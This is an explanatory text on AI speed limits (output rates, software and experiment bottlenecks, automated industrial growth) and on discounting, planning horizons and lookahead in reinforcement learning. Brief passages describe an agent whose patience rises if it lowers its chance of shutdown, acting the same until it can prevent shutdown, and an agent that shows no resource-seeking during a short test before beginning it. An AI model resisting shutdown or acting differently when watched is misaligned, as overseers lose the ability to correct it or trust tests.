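Measurements from 2026 show how fast some leading models write. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, reports 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's model at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis gives two readings for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on different parts of its site, 71 and 54 tokens a second. The fastest figure comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), for a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. The last column assumes three-quarters of a word per token and 150 spoken words a minute.

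| Model | Tokens per second | Compared with human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 54 to 71 | 16 to 21 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 103 | 31 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 225 times |

The Ultrafast service is up to 15 times faster than Erdil's 50 tokens a second, so Erdil's figure reflects a particular kind of hardware, not a law of nature. Faster output can cost more. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that a fast mode for Anthropic's models generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

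Output speed is also a poor guide to how soon an answer arrives. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 took 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer. At 103 tokens a second, that is enough time for about 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The model took an average of 44 minutes per task in the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tests.

### Acting through software

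How fast a model can operate a computer depends on how quickly programs respond as well as how quickly the model reasons. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in simulations of its response times, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. Astra also succeeds more often, completing 72.6% of tasks compared with 65.7%. OpenAI has separately updated the software that connects its models to a computer to speed up computer use, so some of the delay must come from outside the models.

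Suppose a 40-minute task consists of 100 actions. The model computes for 20 seconds before each action, and the software then takes 4 seconds to respond. If the model ran 10,000 times faster, the task would still take almost 7 minutes, about a sixth of the original time, because the software's responses alone add up to 400 seconds.

The model could save more time by sending commands directly to a program, without waiting for a screen to load. If the program ran on the other side of the world, each command and reply would still take at least 134 milliseconds, so 100 of them one after another would take about 13 seconds. Sending several commands at once would help only if the model could choose each one without seeing the replies to the others. Some digital actions, such as making a payment that needs a person's approval or training a large neural network, take much longer whatever the model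 does.

### Waiting for experiments

Experiments limit research in the same way that slow software limits computer use. Suppose a share f of a project's time goes to experiments, and everything else becomes s times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

If experiments take 10% of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, thinking ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times faster, and thinking 100 times faster makes it 9.2 times faster. Even unlimited thinking speed can't make it more than ten times faster.

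Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another of the online supplements to their book. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But they argue that a fast thinker wouldn't leave the experiments as they were:

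- It could find the answer in existing data and skip the experiment.
- It could look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick and less reliable ones in parallel.
- It could test many things at once and use its extra thinking time to untangle the results.
- It could build better equipment, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, in place of a separate laboratory order for each.
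- It could prepare for its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is right.

The first of these is plausible where the evidence already exists. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it before the eclipse observations of 1919. Building for several guesses can work too, but it takes more resources and fails if none of them is right.

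Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because researchers kept improving their methods. This is weaker support than it seems, since 13 years instead of 15 is only about 15% faster. Their better evidence is that improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years, though the new equipment took years to arrive.

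Redesigning experiments to take less time raises the limit on speedup but doesn't remove it. If redesign cuts experiment time from 10% of the original project time to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from 10 to 100. A 10,000-fold speedup would require cutting experiment time a thousandfold. That may be possible for experiments that run entirely in software, but it is much harder when the process being measured is slow. Researchers who want to know whether a hip implant lasts ten years can simulate the wear or speed it up in a machine, but they have to trust that the substitute matches what happens in a patient.

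### How fast automated industry could double

Building things at scale is slower than testing them, because existing factories, mines and power stations have to produce more. Two recent analyses estimate how fast this expansion could happen if machines did all the work.

In the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to start with AI directing human workers. Better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. Further growth would then require robots to build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour.

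The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing's annual value added is about half the value of its buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this by a factor of two to four, so they estimate roughly a year or less.

The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and rushed construction would lengthen this to one to two years, though cheap AI labour might then halve it.

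Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as people and machines learn to build robots more cheaply. They estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. After 18 doublings, in just under six years, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take less than a week.

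They look to biology for a maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. These examples show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that something that copies itself so quickly could also build chip factories. They call their note rough and have limited confidence in its conclusions.

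*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the initial speed in more detail. It combines US government input–output tables, which record how much each of 398 sectors buys from the others, with data on each sector's equipment and how fast it wears out. Binder uses these to calculate the fastest the whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. For example, if machines worth $1 million can make another $610,000 worth of machines a year, after covering materials and wear, the stock doubles in about 1.1 years.

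Binder assumes full automation but no other technological progress. The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as each cost is added. In the first column, plants run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, while in the second they never stop. Binder expects the actual doubling time to lie between the two.

| Costs included | Normal stops (months) | No stops (months) |
|---|---|---|
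| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Also robots and computing | 11 | 7 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Also delays in delivery and construction | 14 | 9 |
| Also consumption by people | 26 | 15 |

The robots in this calculation cost $30,000 each, far less than today's. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing people took ten times as much computing, the doubling time before the later adjustments would still be about 18 months with normal stops. Long construction times also slow growth, because an unfinished factory produces nothing. Binder allows an average delay of six months for buildings, which is at the optimistic end of current practice. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days.

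The calculation also assumes an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Binder expects this transition to take several years, so the first doubling after full automation would probably take longer than the time shown in the table.

The two analyses agree on roughly a year, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method, and both analyses assume that machines can do every job. Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right to doubt full automation. If even a few essential jobs still needed people, the supply of those people would limit how fast the rest of the economy could grow. If machines can do every job, Binder's figures are the better guide to the first few years, because they cover the whole supply chain. Predictions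 of doublings in days or weeks depend on much longer extrapolations.

### Which limit binds first

The first limit on thinking speed is how quickly chips can move data through a long series of steps. Using the same conversion as before, a model that wrote 10,000 times faster than a person speaks would produce about 33,000 tokens a second, or one every 30 microseconds. If each token still took 200 multiplications, one after another, each multiplication would have 0.15 microseconds. The A100's fastest multiplication takes 30 times as long. Light travels 45 metres in 0.15 microseconds, so light delay wouldn't prevent a machine in one building from working at that speed. The Margolus–Levitin and Landauer limits are even further from being reached. Engineers would have to build very different chips and find a way to cool them, but no known law of physics rules out that speed.

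The first limit on digital action is usually how quickly other systems respond, and people are often the slowest part. A system that already has access to the machines it needs can avoid most of this waiting. Each exchange over a global network then takes at least a fraction of a second, so a plan that needs a thousand exchanges, one after another, could finish in a few minutes.

The time needed for experiments, deliveries and construction limits the speed of physical action. If an industry doubles every 14 months, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one would have the equivalent of nearly 12,000 years to think between doublings. It might use that time to find a faster way to build, but once it had the best plan it could find, thinking faster would not get the next factory built sooner. How soon it could act would depend mainly on what equipment already existed and who controlled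 that equipment.

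## What discount functions imply about how far an agent plans

An agent that must wait 14 months for a new factory will build it only if it gives enough weight to rewards that far away. A discount factor γ usually sets this weight. Other discount functions make the agent's planning horizon shrink or grow as it ages, and some lead it to abandon its own plans.

### Remaining mass and the effective horizon

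A discount sequence gives each step t a weight γₜ of zero or more, and the weights must add up to a finite total. The remaining mass at step t is the sum of all the weights from that step on:

Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

The effective horizon from Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, which holds all but a share ε of the remaining mass, is the smallest number of steps h for which

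Γₜ₊ₕ ÷ Γₜ ≤ ε

With geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ, the ratio is γʰ, so the horizon is ln ε ÷ ln γ, rounded up. For ε = 0.05, the horizon is 59 steps at γ = 0.95 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, rewards beyond the horizon can change a plan's value by at most ε, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. But if two plans bring the same rewards for the first 59 steps, an agent with γ = 0.95 will choose between them by their later rewards.

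The table applies the definition, with ε = 0.05, to three kinds of sequence that Hutter and Leike both list, and adds the universal discount.

| Discount | Weight of step t | Remaining mass | Horizon at step 10 | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1 until step 1,000, then 0 | 1,001 − t | 942 | 856 | 96 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ᵗ | 100 × 0.99ᵗ | 299 | 299 | 299 |
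| Power law | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | 190 | 1,900 | 17,100 |
| Universal | 2 to the power −K(t) | no usable formula | not computable | not computable | not computable |

K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number t. Round numbers have short programs, so the universal discount gives step 1,000,000 more weight than most of the six-digit steps before it. Its horizon eventually grows faster than any computable function. This discount is a theoretical extreme, and Leike's thesis excludes it by assuming a computable discount function.

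### Why a power-law agent becomes more patient

Under a power law, the weight of a later reward relative to an earlier one depends on the ratio of their dates. At step 10, a ten-step delay doubles the agent's age, so the later reward has 26% of the weight of an immediate one. At step 1,000, the same delay adds 1% to the agent's age, and the later reward has 98% of the weight. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away has 90% of the weight of an immediate one at every age.

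The change can matter a great deal to someone watching the agent. In the earlier investment example, an agent gives up an income of 1 per step for 100 steps and then earns 10 per step. An agent with a constant γ either starts investing at once or never does. An agent with the power law in the table collects its ordinary income for 45 steps and starts the investment at step 46. Observers who tested it for 40 steps would see no interest in gathering resources.

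*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a switch of this kind in a simulation. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or go without for five steps and receive 1,000 on the sixth. With a power-law discount, it took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally pursued only the large one. But the discount described in the paper doesn't explain the delay. Even at step 1, it makes the large reward worth about 164 and six small ones about 10, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward immediately. The program's approximate search may have caused the delay.

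An agent that grows more patient has more reason to explore. Hutter notes that for any γ below 1, an agent choosing among slot machines with unknown odds may settle on an inferior one for good. Trying another machine means giving up a few steps' income, and the benefit of finding a better one lasts about as long as the agent's horizon. If the horizon keeps growing, the trial eventually becomes worthwhile. However, such agents are harder to analyse. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which proposes a general learning agent, extends its results beyond geometric discounting only to sequences that decay faster than a geometric one, which excludes power laws.

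### Preference reversals

An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to carry out its earlier plans when the time comes. People often aren't. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe such behaviour, gives a reward n days away a weight of 1/(1 + κn). A larger κ (kappa) means less patience. With κ = 0.2, the two offers have these values:

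| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $14.29 | $15.28 |
| 5 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 0 | $100.00 | $91.67 |

The preference flips when five days remain, although the offers haven't changed. Someone who foresaw this 30 days ahead would pay up to 99 cents to make the $100 unavailable. Lattimore and Hutter analyse such an agent as a series of players, one for each step, who want different things. An inconsistent agent could still do harm, since it may have a reason to take steps now that its later self can't undo.

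Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when an agent avoids reversals in every possible environment. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

For the agent's ranking of plans to stay the same as it ages, all the weights must rise or fall by the same factor. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between two dates' weights changed, someone could offer the agent a reward on each date with a break-even ratio between the old ratio and the new one, and the agent's preference would reverse. In the dollar example, the weight of day 31 relative to day 30 starts at 0.97 and falls to 0.83, passing the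 break-even ratio of 100/110, or 0.91.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the length of the delay, only geometric discounting is consistent. The ratio between the weights for today and tomorrow must equal the ratio for any other two consecutive days, so each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. Weights attached to fixed dates are consistent whatever their pattern. The power-law agent grows more patient without changing its plan, because at step 1 it already intends to start the investment at step 46.

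A moving window, in which the agent always counts the next few steps equally and ignores the rest, fails the test. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step n and collect a single reward of n/(n+1). If it counts only two steps, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The next reward is always larger, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.95 stops at step 4 and collects 4/5.

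Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in games, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also show that cutting off a consistent discount sequence does little harm if the cut-off is far enough away.

### When a larger γ makes no difference

Some researchers avoid choosing a discount factor by judging an agent on its average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent that wastes its first million steps can score as well as one that doesn't. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, discuss a stricter standard that David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself. Such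 a policy therefore also maximizes long-run average reward.

Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. The proof considers only policies that assign one fixed action to each state, since one of these is always optimal, and there are finitely many of them. Each policy's value from a given state, as a function of γ, is a ratio of two polynomials. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely many times. Since there are finitely many pairs, no crossings occur once γ is close enough to 1. From there the ranking of policies doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal at one such γ stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

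With a low battery, the can-collecting robot introduced at the start should recharge whenever γ is above one half. So a robot with γ = 0.51 and one with γ = 0.9999 act identically, even though their 5% horizons are 5 steps and 29,956 steps.

The last crossing can also be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews constructions with chance events in which 1/(1−γ) must reach the order of 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states, or about a million for 60 states. Problems with infinitely many states may have no threshold. In the example of the reward n/(n+1), an agent with γ = 0.95 stops at step 4 and one with γ = 0.999 stops at step 31, and the wait keeps growing as γ approaches 1.

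A cap on γ would therefore prevent a dangerous long-term plan only if it were below the threshold at which that plan becomes the best one. Grand-Clément and Petrik can calculate an upper bound on that threshold when they know every reward and probability in the problem, but nobody knows all of these for the real world.

### From steps to hours

Because γ is applied once per step, a 5% horizon of 299 steps lasts about 0.3 seconds for a controller that acts every millisecond and about 25 years for a planner that acts once a month.

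If a developer divides each step into m shorter ones and wants to keep the agent equally patient in outside time, the new discount factor must be the m-th root of the old one. An agent that acts once a day with γ = 0.99 is as patient as one that acts once a second with γ = 0.99999988. Someone who compared the two factors without the step lengths would wrongly conclude that the second agent is much more far-sighted.

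Discounting per action causes a further problem when actions differ in length. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 10 either by completing one action that takes a week or by completing two actions that take two minutes in total. If it discounts by 10% for each action, the slow route is worth 9 and the fast one 8.1. The agent chooses the slow route because its discount depends only on the number of actions. Discounting by elapsed time would reverse the choice.

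### What γ stands for

Even with the step length settled, γ may not describe what an agent values. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that a γ close to 1 is a reasonable choice for the problem itself in some applications, such as finance. In others, developers add discounting for technical reasons, such as making the learning process converge or reducing random variation in its estimates. They may also choose a lower γ than the task seems to call for because the agent learns better with it.

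Discounting can also represent risk. Lattimore and Hutter mention that it can be interpreted as an agent having a probability of 1−γ of dying at each step and not caring what happens afterwards. An agent that values all its future rewards equally but faces a 1% chance of shutdown at every step will behave as if γ were 0.99. If it finds a way to halve that chance, it will behave as if γ were 0.995, and its 5% horizon will double from 299 steps to 598. An agent that just cares less about later rewards can't lengthen its horizon this way. The two agents could make the same choices until they had an opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

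### OpenAI Five's discount schedule

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base over about 45 minutes. During the training run that OpenAI (2018) described in June, the company gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes of game time. For comparison, it listed the longest half-lives in two well-known earlier papers on reinforcement learning, which were 0.5 and 4.4 seconds.

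The conversion was possible because OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that ran at 30 frames a second, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds. If it had acted on every frame with the same γ, each half-life would have been a quarter as long. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the final report on the project, uses the step length divided by 1−γ instead of the half-life, and reports that this figure rose from 60 to 840 seconds over training. The last row below corresponds to 840 seconds.

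| γ | Half-life | Step length ÷ (1−γ) | 5% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 0.999841 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |

The first and last values of γ differ by less than 0.002, yet the horizon grows more than twelvefold, from a small part of a match to nearly all of it. Depending on the definition, the final system's horizon is 10, 14 or 42 minutes of game time. The training games ran at about half speed, so each minute of game time took roughly two minutes of real time.

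OpenAI Five used a neural network to choose each action directly from what it observed and remembered, without search, so none of the figures measures how many moves it looked ahead. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the training method traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. To account for anything later than that, the network had to rely on what it had learned about which situations tend to lead to rewards. The system gave up gold for control of the map, and OpenAI took this as a sign that it was pursuing long-term rewards.

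Raising γ seemed to help. When OpenAI resumed training from a skilled version with a horizon of 180 seconds, versions with longer horizons won more often, though the gains shrank towards the longest settings of 6 to 12 minutes. But a higher γ didn't guarantee a stronger system. OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch and raised its horizon only to 360 seconds. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose horizon was 840 seconds. Rerun had the advantage of training on the final version of the game and network from the beginning, so its wins don't show that the shorter horizon was better.

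## When looking further ahead improves decisions

Rerun beat OpenAI Five with a horizon less than half as long, but the two systems also differed in how they trained. Better controlled experiments show that planning further ahead can make decisions worse. Looking further ahead does no harm to an agent with a perfect model and unlimited time to think, but real agents have imperfect models and rough estimates of how good distant positions are, and errors in either can harm long plans more than short ones.

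### Planning with a model learned from little data

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested agents that plan with a smaller discount factor (γ) than the one used to score them. Each agent estimates from experience how likely each action is to lead to each state, then follows the policy that would be best if those estimates were exactly right. Agents with little experience scored higher when they planned with a γ well below the one used for scoring.

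An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step for staying where it is. It can spend a step leaving through any of ten doors, each of which has a 40% chance of leading to a room with a reward of 1 per step and otherwise leads to a room with no reward. The agent can't come back, so it should stay. But it doesn't know the 40% figure and has only three recorded passages through each door from which to estimate it. It leaves if, for any door, γ times the estimated chance of reaching the better room is above 0.5.

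With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves if any door has at least two successes in three recorded passages, and the chance that at least one of the ten doors does is 99%. With γ = 0.7, the agent needs three out of three, and the chance falls to 48%. With 100 recorded passages per door, even the agent with γ = 0.99 leaves only 16% of the time. A planner picks the plan that looks best, and when data are scarce, the model often overrates that plan.

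A short horizon has its own cost. If one door led to the good room 60% of the time, leaving through it would be right, but an agent with γ = 0.7 would stay even if it knew the odds exactly. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound that adds the two costs together. For rewards between 0 and 1,

loss ≤ (γₛ − γ) ÷ ((1 − γₛ)(1 − γ)) + 2 ÷ (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here γₛ is the scoring discount factor, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. N is the number of policies that are best at the planning γ for at least one set of transition probabilities. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from a short horizon, which disappears when γ equals γₛ. The second term is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

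N explains why a long horizon leads to overfitting, which means fitting a plan to accidents in the data. At γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, so the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are (barring ties). As γ rises, more policies become candidates, meaning that they would be best under some transition probabilities, and none drops out. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates once γ is high enough. With more candidates, errors in the model are more likely to make a bad one look best.

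Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated N by generating random environments of this size, and found that it rose gradually from 1 to about 20. Their estimate is probably too low, because random sampling rarely produces the special cases behind the figure of 256. The table uses it with γₛ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05.

| Planning γ | Cost of short horizon | Cost of model error, n = 10,000 | Cost of model error, n = 1,000,000 |
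|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 17.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 440 | 44 |

Of these four values of γ, 0.9 gives the lowest total with 10,000 observations and 0.99 gives the lowest with a million. Arumugam and colleagues report that γ = 0 gives the lowest bound below 50,000 observations, which doesn't match the formula. No loss can exceed 100 here, so most of these totals guarantee almost nothing. The bound explains why the best γ rises with the amount of data, but it is too loose to use for choosing γ.

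The experiments show a much larger effect. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave agents between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random steps each. The scoring γ was 0.99. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. By the 1/(1−γ) measure, the best agents planned less than three steps ahead, although the score counted about 100 steps. These environments suit short horizons, though, because each action can lead to any of five randomly chosen states, so an agent's current action soon has little effect on which state it is in.

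Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks and an episode lasts hundreds of steps. The agent had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures before each move. A moderate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So limited computing time can have the same effect as limited data.

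An agent can keep a long horizon without overfitting if something else stops it from relying too heavily on its model. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment with random environments, then kept γ at its full value and made agents plan as if they would sometimes act at random. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as data increased, almost the reverse of the results for γ. They also reduced overfitting in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, by restricting the complexity of the policy.

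Knowledge from other tasks can also make it worth planning further ahead. In *POMRL* (2022), Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues combined an agent's own estimates with an accurate average model of similar tasks. The more weight the agent gave this average, the longer its best planning horizon. The best horizon can also vary within a task. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents learned more efficiently when they used shorter horizons from states where model errors tended to accumulate. Lefebvre and Durand conclude that shorter horizons may help most when an agent can't observe the full state of its environment.

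### Delaying a loss until it is out of sight

Even with a perfect model, a search that stops early depends on an evaluation of the position where it stops. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Berliner described a resulting weakness of chess programs, the horizon effect. He explained in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that a program can't take into account anything its evaluation function can't detect in the position where the search stops.

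In the classic example, which ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells, black pawns are certain to capture a white bishop. Suppose White is a program that looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and can delay the capture by offering a pawn that Black must take. Every other move loses the bishop, worth three pawns, on the second half-move. Offering the pawn loses only that pawn within the three half-moves, because it postpones the bishop's capture to the fourth. The program therefore gives up the pawn, faces the same choice on its next turn, and may give up several pawns before losing the bishop anyway.

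Searching five half-moves ahead doesn't solve this, because the program can delay the bishop's loss past the search depth by giving up two pawns, which it still counts as a smaller loss. At seven half-moves, the delay would take three pawns, so the program would gain nothing from it. A more direct remedy is to continue the search past its normal depth until no important captures are pending.

Berliner argued that programs of this type could not be extended to master level. They later far surpassed that level, largely because faster machines let them search deeper. In chess, then, searching deeper has improved play much more than errors at the horizon have harmed it.

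### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Looking further ahead does not improve decisions in every game. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that there are infinitely many games in which deeper minimax search makes a program's choices more and more random. Minimax search assumes that each player will choose the move with the best evaluation for their own side.

In the simplest of these games, every position has two moves and is a forced win for one side. The table shows how often a program whose evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions finds the winning move when only one of the two moves wins.

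| Search depth (moves) | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |

Errors accumulate at positions where both of a player's moves lose, because the search wrongly scores the position as a win if the evaluation mistakes either move for a win. If the evaluation makes that mistake 10% of the time for each move, the search makes it 19% of the time for the position. After enough layers, the winning and losing moves usually receive the same value, so the program has to choose at random.

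Nau's theorem assumes that errors are independent of each other and equally common at every depth, that the game tree has a regular structure, and that the search stops before the end of the game. A search that reaches the end makes no errors. The theorem does not seem to apply to chess, because neighbouring positions have similar values and some mistakes become obvious a few moves later.

Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions even when the evaluation improves towards the end of the game. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau analysed a game in which players take turns cutting a board of random 0s and 1s in half and discarding one half. The player who moves last wins if the remaining square is a 1. Counting the 1s is a much better guide near the end than at the start. Deeper search tended to help with up to seven moves left, but with more than seven,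 it hurt increasingly often as the number of remaining moves grew.

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that looking further ahead can also worsen decisions in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. The risk is greater when each position offers many moves, when neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and when the evaluation makes only coarse distinctions. *Thinking Too Much* investigates the same problem in pathfinding for characters in commercial computer games, where deeper search uses up scarce computing time even when it makes the choice worse.

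### How a good evaluation replaces depth

If an agent has an accurate model and discounts future rewards, a simple formula relates depth to the quality of the evaluation. Suppose an agent searches k steps ahead, then relies on a value function that is wrong by at most ε. Its policy falls short of the best one by at most

2γᵏε ÷ (1−γ)

Each extra step of search multiplies this limit by γ. Halving the value function's largest error therefore lowers the limit as much as searching one half-life deeper, which is about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. With two actions available at every step, an exhaustive search 69 steps deeper would examine about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many sequences. Nau's games have no discounting, so nothing shrinks the errors as the search deepens.

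An evaluation can be useful without being accurate. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how much lookahead an agent needs if it assumes that it will act at random afterwards. Their planner tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations to the end of the episode, and averages the total rewards. It takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process at the next step. With A actions available, Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as

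H = k + log_A m

H is the smallest value that any choice of k gives when m is just large enough for the planner to have at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Over an episode of T steps, the planner uses T² × Aᴴ steps of experience. H measures how hard a task is to solve by shallow search, and is unrelated to the "effective horizon" that describes how quickly an agent discounts rewards.

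A planner faces a task with ten steps and two possible actions at each step, one of which is correct. If every correct action adds a point to a total awarded at the end, random play scores an average of 5.5 after a correct first action and 4.5 after a wrong one. The planner can detect this difference with a modest number of random continuations, although the reward is ten steps away. If the task gives a reward only for ten correct actions in a row, random play after a correct first action succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, and the planner needs about 355 continuations for a 50% chance of seeing at least one success. H is then close to the full length of the task.

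An older measure, the effective planning window, is the number of steps whose rewards an agent must consider to choose correctly. It is ten in both versions of this task, because nothing beyond the window affects it.

To test their measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments with tables of every state, action and reward. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (another set of video games) and 33 small grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In about two-thirds of the environments (104), an agent can find the best policy by looking one step ahead and assuming random play after that. Nearly all the rest require looking only a few steps ahead. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found the best policy in 77% of the environments where one step was enough and in only 29% of the others.

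The next table shows how well different measures predicted the results of PPO and DQN, another common algorithm. The correlations are between the predicted and actual amounts of experience each algorithm needed. The percentages show how often a measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would find the best policy within five million steps.

| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Correct, PPO | Correct, DQN |
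|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw's effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| The other algorithm's results | 0.77 | 0.77 | 85% | 99% |
| Always predicting success | none | none | 61% | 75% |

Laidlaw's measure predicts how much experience an algorithm needs about as well as one algorithm's results predict the other's, but it predicts whether DQN succeeds only slightly better than the planning window does. All the environments are deterministic, and calculating H requires the complete tables, which nobody has for the real world. The measure also ignores generalization, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar ones. Most of the environments come from games that give players frequent signs of progress, so shallow lookahead may suffice less often elsewhere.

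Designers can also change the reward instead of making the agent look further ahead, as in the reward shaping described earlier. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained a simulated one-legged robot with different discount factors and scored it on its undiscounted total reward. Performance was best at about γ = 0.99. Lower values made the robot too short-sighted, and higher values made learning unstable. They then trained a substitute reward so that a short-sighted agent maximizing it would also do well on the original total. This improved the robot's results at every γ up to 0.99, without making it plan further ahead.

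### Accurate predictions and poor plans

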